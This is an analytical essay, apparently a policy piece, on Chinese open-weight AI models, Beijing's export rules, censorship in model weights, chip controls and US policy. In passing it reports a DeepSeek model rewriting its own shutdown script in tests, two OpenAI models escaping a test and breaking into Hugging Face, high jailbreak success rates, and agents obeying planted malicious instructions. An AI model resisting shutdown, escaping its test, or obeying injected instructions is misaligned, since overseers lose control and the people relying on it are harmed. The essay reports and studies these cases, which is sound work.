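| Visits to chatbot websites | American models had 93% in August 2025; in December ChatGPT had 5.7 billion visits and DeepSeek 451 million | All use through APIs or on people's own servers |

The most downloaded model of late 2025 was a small ByteDance program for captioning videos, built on Qwen. Few people have heard of it, which suggests that downloads are a loose measure of influence and can overstate it. The web traffic figures understate the influence of open-weight models, because much of their use is inside other companies' products. Airbnb, for instance, uses Qwen in its customer service chatbot, but the chatbot's users aren't counted as visitors to Alibaba.

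None of these numbers measures income, but popularity did help MiniMax raise $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its share price doubled on the first day.

### Which explanation fits best?

The timing favours the commercial account. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and a month later OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues describe these as twin shocks that made Chinese developers rush to build their own models, and open-weight models soon became prominent. By Epoch AI's count, which Luong cites, there were 32 open Chinese models in 2022 and 337 in 2025, and the open ones outnumbered the closed ones from 2023. The government began to promote open AI loudly only after R1, and the ethos, by Xu's own account, was at least several years older than the boom. Neither the government's promotion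 nor the ethos changed much in 2022, but the labs were suddenly behind, short of chips and unknown abroad.

Meta's behaviour also suggests that companies open their models while that helps them catch up, and reconsider once rivals benefit more than they do. Meta was the most prominent American advocate of open weights, but by late 2025 it was reportedly planning to keep its next flagship model closed, partly because Chinese labs had learned so much from its Llama models.

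DeepSeek doesn't fit this pattern well. In January 2025 it had no sales to promote, yet it published its methods in more detail than any customer needed. Xu's explanation is better here, and it also accounts for choices that a purely commercial lab would probably not have made, such as a licence with no conditions for large companies. The state has mainly permitted these releases, and it can withdraw that permission.

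### Will Beijing allow it to continue?

Schneider doubted that Chinese labs would keep releasing their weights. He said that a model on a laptop in January 2025 could write poetry but couldn't hack a city's hospitals, and he thought Beijing would control what labs released once models could do such things. Xu answered with signs of official support. DeepSeek had given the industry ministry a success to report against its 2025 target, and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, had told the United Nations that China wanted to use open-source AI to help poorer countries. Xu said he had no idea beyond that.

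Official support grew for more than a year. In his annual address in March 2026, the premier promised to develop open-source communities. Then Chinese officials began to worry about Anthropic's Mythos, a model with formidable hacking abilities. In July, The Straits Times reported in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) that the authorities had discussed limiting access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. On the same day, Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, quoted analysts who thought the rules might soon change.

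Nine days later Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "We must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing." Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, pointed out that Xi's next theme was "security and controllability". Chinese leaders have insisted for years on having both development and security. Webster concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance them for open-weight models, although many people thought Xi's remarks had settled the question.

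The ChinaTalk staff also disagreed about the speech. Ottinger read it as reassurance for developers who remembered what the state had done to Jack Ma. Zakaria guessed that some labs wanted to close their models and that Xi was telling them not to, which would mean the government is now keeping weights open against those labs' commercial interests.

The same group had sketched three ways in which Beijing might deal with a Chinese model as capable as Mythos:

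- **Let It Rip.** The lab publishes the weights as usual, because no official has checked what the model can do.
- **China's Glasswing.** Selected companies and ministries get the model first and repair their systems, as American companies did under Anthropic's Project Glasswing. A weaker version comes out later.
- **Black Box.** The state takes the model for its own use, partly nationalises the lab and lets it release only a reduced version.

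Schneider, Ottinger and Zakaria each gave the Black Box scenario a 15% chance. Schneider also asked some chatbots, and Kimi's estimate was 45%, though that is not evidence. The main disagreement was over whether officials would recognise a dangerous model in time. Zakaria thought that regulators did not test for hacking or biological risks. Irene Zhang, who wrote the scenario, replied that the internet regulator probably talks to the labs often enough to know what is coming. Ottinger got the impression from her visits that labs make their models only as safe as the law requires, which would leave nobody to raise the alarm. A Glasswing would also require Chinese technology companies to give their best work to direct competitors, and Zhang could not think of a time they had cooperated on anything.

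In October the government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's export control list, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict tools that find security flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licences for open-source exports. It also does not cover foreign customers' access through APIs, websites and apps. Public comment closed on 15 November.

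The word "already" could be important. Nobody can recall weights that are online, so the rules would presumably apply when a lab first publishes a model with a restricted ability. The lab could still sell API access to the same model without a licence. A company with a very capable model would then have a legal reason, as well as a commercial one, to keep its weights private.

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 that same month, while the draft was still pending. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), thought Beijing was showing that it could stop the releases but didn't yet want to. Schneider was therefore right about the direction and the reason, although the draft took 21 months to arrive and is less strict on open source than he feared. Xu's "no idea" also looks reasonable, since Beijing itself seemed undecided a year and a half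 later.

The labs may close their models without being ordered to. Xu attributes their openness to the convictions of particular people, who may leave. The notes to his March 2026 episode mention a shake-up at Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, as a sign of the limits of China's AI labs. Qwen has more outside developers building on its work than any other Chinese team, so a decision there to stop releasing weights would matter more than at any other Chinese lab.

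DeepSeek has started to set conditions on releasing its weights. Under a policy it published on 3 December 2026, permission to host a model no longer includes permission to release its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The company will compare each new model with the strongest open and closed rivals in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation, and loss of human control. It will run these tests without the safety filters that it uses on its servers and that downloaded copies lack. In a recent outside evaluation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without such filters and in 12% with them.

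DeepSeek can release a model under the normal procedure if it is weaker than the best open rival in all four areas. A model that matches the best open rival needs extra safeguards and the approval of an ethics committee. If a model reaches the level of the leading closed models in any area, DeepSeek will release the weights only after an analysis shows a margin of safety below certain red lines. Most of these thresholds are relative to other models, so once a competitor publishes something more dangerous, a model that DeepSeek had been holding back may qualify for release under the normal procedure.

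## What Chinese open-weight models mean for US policy

American companies already rely on these models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on US servers, where they handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The food delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything, so a tariff would raise no money and the other usual tools of trade policy would have little effect.

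### Do the models carry Chinese censorship abroad?

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that if everyone was going to use one open model, it should be American. He warned that DeepSeek's model would not say anything negative about Xi Jinping and denied the Tiananmen Square massacre. Schneider quoted the remarks in the ChinaTalk interview and called the concern overblown, because hardly anyone asks a chatbot about Tiananmen. Xu noted that Zuckerberg had for years used an "Xi or me" argument that a Chinese rival will take Meta's place if regulators restrain it.

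Xu also replied that most of the censorship comes from filters on DeepSeek's website, so it doesn't apply when other companies host the model. Perplexity was attracting users by promising uncensored answers from its own copy of R1. He concluded that censorship wouldn't affect a business running R1 on a cloud such as Azure for work like summarising customer calls.

Later tests found more censorship in the weights than Xu allowed for. In *R1dacted*, Naseh and colleagues (2025) assembled a large set of politically sensitive prompts that R1 refuses and other models answer. They studied R1 as a local model, so filters on DeepSeek's website can't explain the refusals.

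Perplexity found that hosting R1 wasn't enough. *Open-sourcing R1 1776* (2025) announced a version that the company had retrained. Its experts listed about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors, and the company trained the model on 40,000 prompts about them. On a test of more than 1,000 questions, the new version rarely evaded questions, and its reasoning scores hardly changed. The censorship had affected more than questions about history. One of Perplexity's examples was a question an investor could easily ask, about how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price. The original R1 ignored it and recited Beijing's position on Taiwan.

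Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper machines, can also partly undo retraining. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that a smaller version of Perplexity's model answered freely at full precision, but some of the refusals returned after quantisation.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, ran the US government's main test of DeepSeek's models. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) compared R1, an updated R1 and V3.1 with three OpenAI models and one Anthropic model on 19 benchmarks. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights.

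| Test | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives repeated | four times as many | baseline |
| Overtly malicious requests answered after a common "jailbreak", a prompt that gets round safety training | 94% (updated R1) | 8% |
| Likelihood that an AI agent obeys malicious instructions planted in its task | 12 times as high (updated R1) | baseline |

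CAISI is part of Lutnick's department, which wants American models to look good, but anyone can download the same weights and check its results. The two security results matter more to most businesses than the political one. Later in 2025, CAISI also found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but much less in English, Spanish and Arabic. Such censorship would affect Chinese speakers abroad but not most other users.

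A subtler worry is that political training could make a model worse at tasks unrelated to politics. The security company CrowdStrike (2025) tested this in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* by giving R1's raw weights the same programming tasks with and without irrelevant political details. R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time without such details, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought deliberate sabotage unlikely and suspected a side effect of training the model to follow the party line. A side effect is arguably harder to guard against, because nobody, including DeepSeek, knows where else it will appear.

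A buyer can test for such flaws only if it knows which model it has. Anysphere built Composer 2, a model for its coding program Cursor, on a Moonshot model, but this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. The two House committees whose inquiry IANS describes are critical of Chinese models, but they agree with Xu that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

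### Do export controls work?

Xu told Schneider that the controls had "worked reasonably well", since Chinese labs would otherwise have got much further. He distinguished the controls, a tactic, from the strategy behind them. The Biden administration called this strategy "small yard, high fence", which means guarding a few sensitive technologies strictly and leaving other trade alone. Xu thought people who said DeepSeek had discredited the controls were confusing the tactic with the strategy. The bigger unknown was whether Trump would keep the strategy.

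Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just made the case for tighter controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He argued that better methods cut the cost of training a model of a given ability by about three quarters every year, so V3 cost roughly what the trend predicted. Labs spend the savings on stronger models, so their total spending keeps rising. Amodei expected AI that surpasses almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. He thought China might smuggle in tens of thousands but was unlikely to get millions that way. Well-enforced controls would then determine whether China had such AI at the same time as the United States, and he feared how China would use it militarily.

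Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek, but events since then have supported his point about efficiency. DeepSeek, the most efficient lab of its day, later raised more than 150 billion yuan, much of it for computing power.

The opposing case is that scarcity made Chinese labs better. DW, the German broadcaster, describes Chinese companies turning to "good enough" open models because they could not get the best chips. V3 is a good example. Nvidia had slowed the H800's links to comply with the first controls, and DeepSeek's software for moving data partly made up for this. But labs with more and faster chips can use the same published methods. Liang would evidently have preferred more chips, since the most reliable leak from his meeting with the premier, according to Xu, was that he had asked for them.

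### Huawei and CUDA

Schneider raised a longer-term danger. R1 could run on Huawei's Ascend 910 chips, so if the world standardised on DeepSeek's models, countries that had trouble buying American chips might choose Huawei's.

Xu thought the main obstacle was software. Most AI developers write their programs in PyTorch, a free framework that passes each calculation to a highly tuned routine called a kernel. On Nvidia's chips, the kernels depend on CUDA, and programmers have spent almost two decades improving them. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature, so a model may run slowly even on a powerful Ascend chip. DeepSeek's engineers wrote low-level instructions for Nvidia's chips that don't work on Huawei's, but their knowledge of where a model wastes time would carry over. If they shared it, Xu said, they could weaken what he called "sort of the American moat".

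Some of this has happened. Huawei announced in August 2025 that it would make CANN open source. The following month DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, which ran on Huawei's Ascend chips on the day of its release, and published kernels in TileLang, a programming language that isn't tied to Nvidia. Training has been harder; Olcott and Wu (2025) reported in the Financial Times's *DeepSeek's next AI model delayed by attempt to use Chinese chips* that DeepSeek had failed to train a model on Ascend chips and had gone back to Nvidia's, keeping Huawei's for running the finished model. By July 2026 Chinese labs had models with trillions of weights. Chan (2026) said in *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* that many people outside China had not thought Chinese hardware could produce models of that size.

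The danger of large chip exports from China still looks remote, because Huawei can't make enough chips. Schneider told Mallaby in July 2026 that the rest of the world had 10 to 13 times as much computing power as China and would keep that lead for five years. He expected China to export models but few chips, because it would gain more from using Huawei's chips at home than from building data centres in Zambia.

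### Chip rules and the capability gap

Xu's distinction between tactic and strategy helps explain what Washington has done since. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip much more powerful than any the Biden administration had allowed, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule for judging such sales case by case. The most advanced chips remained banned.

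The Trump administration then closed a gap in the old rules, which had let Chinese companies rent American chips in foreign data centres. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that a rule of 16 November 2026 requires overseas data centres that serve customers from China to identify the end users. The rule also adds licence requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, during which Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Trump suggested that Lutnick, who had promised at his confirmation hearing to be "very strong" on enforcement, might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to protect relations with Beijing.

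The gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, a figure Mahmood (2026) cited to Congress. Raschka (2026) calculated that on 3 December the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI (2026) found a larger gap in cybersecurity, where open-weight models were six to seven months behind.

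Nobody can observe how far Chinese labs would have got without the controls, so a three-month gap doesn't prove that the controls failed. The labs also had chips that the controls were meant to deny them. Pearson (2026) reports in *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says* that a House committee accuses China of "sophisticated smuggling networks". Renting the chips was legal. Part of the narrowing may therefore reflect weak enforcement. Another part may come from distillation, though Chan argues that distillation alone can't explain a gap this small. The comparison also leaves out stronger models that American labs haven't released. Benchmarks measure the best model a country can build, while a chip shortage mostly limits how many people can use it.

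### Should Washington restrict open weights?

In the interview, Xu suggested treating AI differently depending on its use. He associated military uses with conflict and business uses with productivity, and said nobody would care whether a cure for cancer came from a democracy. He doubted that current models made weapons much more harmful, and he worried more about rogue individuals and terrorists than about states. He thought cyberattacks were the most plausible danger.

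The difficulty is that the same file serves all three purposes. Xu said, for example, that the Pentagon's biggest gain from AI was in managing its supplies, a job for ordinary business software. He also admitted that makers of open-source software mostly don't know who is using it, which he called "both the beauty and curse" of openness. A clearer example is a July 2026 tender from China's army for a cyber training facility, which required DeepSeek, according to IANS. Another military project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. In 2025, Schneider already thought it was probably impossible to keep AI from the Chinese military, and that governments should try to prevent disasters such as a lone attacker with a bioweapon.

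By June 2026 Xu was defending open models more firmly. He and Nathan Lambert self-published an op-ed, *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, after several outlets turned it down. Their main argument is that open models are the only real competition to Anthropic and OpenAI, which they call a duopoly, and that many American start-ups can't afford the duopoly's prices. They also argue that if Washington restricts open models because the best ones are Chinese, American research will suffer and other countries will use the Chinese models anyway. They would rather see more support for open models at home.

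The op-ed is less convincing on safety. It quotes the programmers' saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", but that saying refers to code people can read. Nobody can find a hidden flaw by reading 671 billion weights, and releasing a corrected version does not replace the copies already in use. The op-ed says that the security implications of very capable open models are "worth monitoring", but it does not discuss rogue users, who had worried Xu more than states did.

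The strongest case for restriction begins with those users. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China cite a report by an American AI developer that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. Its ability to do this was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Z.ai's weights are public, and removing the safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. In September and October 2026 an attacker broke into several large South Korean financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that used a DeepSeek model.

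This argument doesn't depend on how many months Chinese models trail American ones, because a model capable of attacking a bank is dangerous even if an American one is better. CNAS (2026) therefore recommends that officials judge Chinese systems by what they can do. But defenders benefit from open weights too. When two OpenAI models escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, the company used a Chinese model to work out what had happened, according to Mallaby.

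The argument about dependence is weaker. The committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. DoorDash told them that replacing one deeply embedded model would take six months, but that it could drop most others almost immediately. Schneider likewise told Mallaby that customers can keep switching models, whereas a country that buys Huawei's network is locked in.

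Washington has considered tougher measures than it has adopted. In 2025 officials discussed putting several Chinese labs on the Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying listed firms without a licence. They also considered making American hosts liable for security breaches involving Chinese models. Colleagues who favoured light regulation blocked both ideas, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The arrival of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived them. One of Axios' sources said that every three to five months, leading American labs or their allies had proposed a ban on open models.

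The White House then narrowed its focus to distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration defended open weights but accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable model, and threatened sanctions over such copying. In the same week, British and American government testers found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at hacking than other leading models. In August the administration agreed to a voluntary system for checking closed models before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the agreement explicitly exempts released open models.

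| Proposal | Effect | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List entries for DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms | American companies would need a licence to supply them | An interagency panel approved them; the administration had held off by June 2026 to avoid friction with Beijing |
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal agencies could not use Chinese models or software built on them | Introduced on 1 October 2026 |
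| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | The Defense Department could not use models from ten Chinese developers, or models derived from them | Not yet law in mid-October 2026 |
| The House committees' 12 recommendations | Among other things, no Chinese models in federal contract work or sensitive parts of critical infrastructure | Published on 20 November 2026 |

The first row draws on *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes the two bills and reports that no Chinese open-weight lab had been added to the Entity List over distillation by October. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the House recommendations, including an "AI bill of materials" that would show buyers which models a product contains.

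Private companies can therefore still use Chinese models. Adding a developer to the Entity List might change less than supporters expect, since Z.ai is already on the list and anyone can still download its weights. Limits on government purchases are easier to enforce because agencies can demand to know what they are buying. These limits could also reduce private use, since a software company that wants federal contracts may avoid Chinese models altogether.

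Schneider gave a different answer in 2025, when he reluctantly supported chip controls. He said people would have celebrated R1 if it had come from almost any other country, and that restricting who can work on AI would have "global social costs". But he thought AI had at least a one-in-ten chance of soon bringing a dramatic military advantage, and that this was enough to justify the controls.

By July 2026 he was emphasising computing power even more. He argued to Mallaby that rivals can copy models and produce their own data, but that chips are hard to make and easy to count. Even if the next Kimi equalled the best Claude, China's security ministry would have perhaps a tenth or a hundredth as many chips to run it on. Criminals would have fewer still, and they will need more as models grow. Chip controls can therefore limit the use of a model even when its weights cannot be recalled. However,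 the South Korean breaches suggest that attackers don't need to wait for the largest models. Schneider expected an awkward two or three years before defences improved, and he worried most about institutions like the central banks of Nigeria and Kenya.
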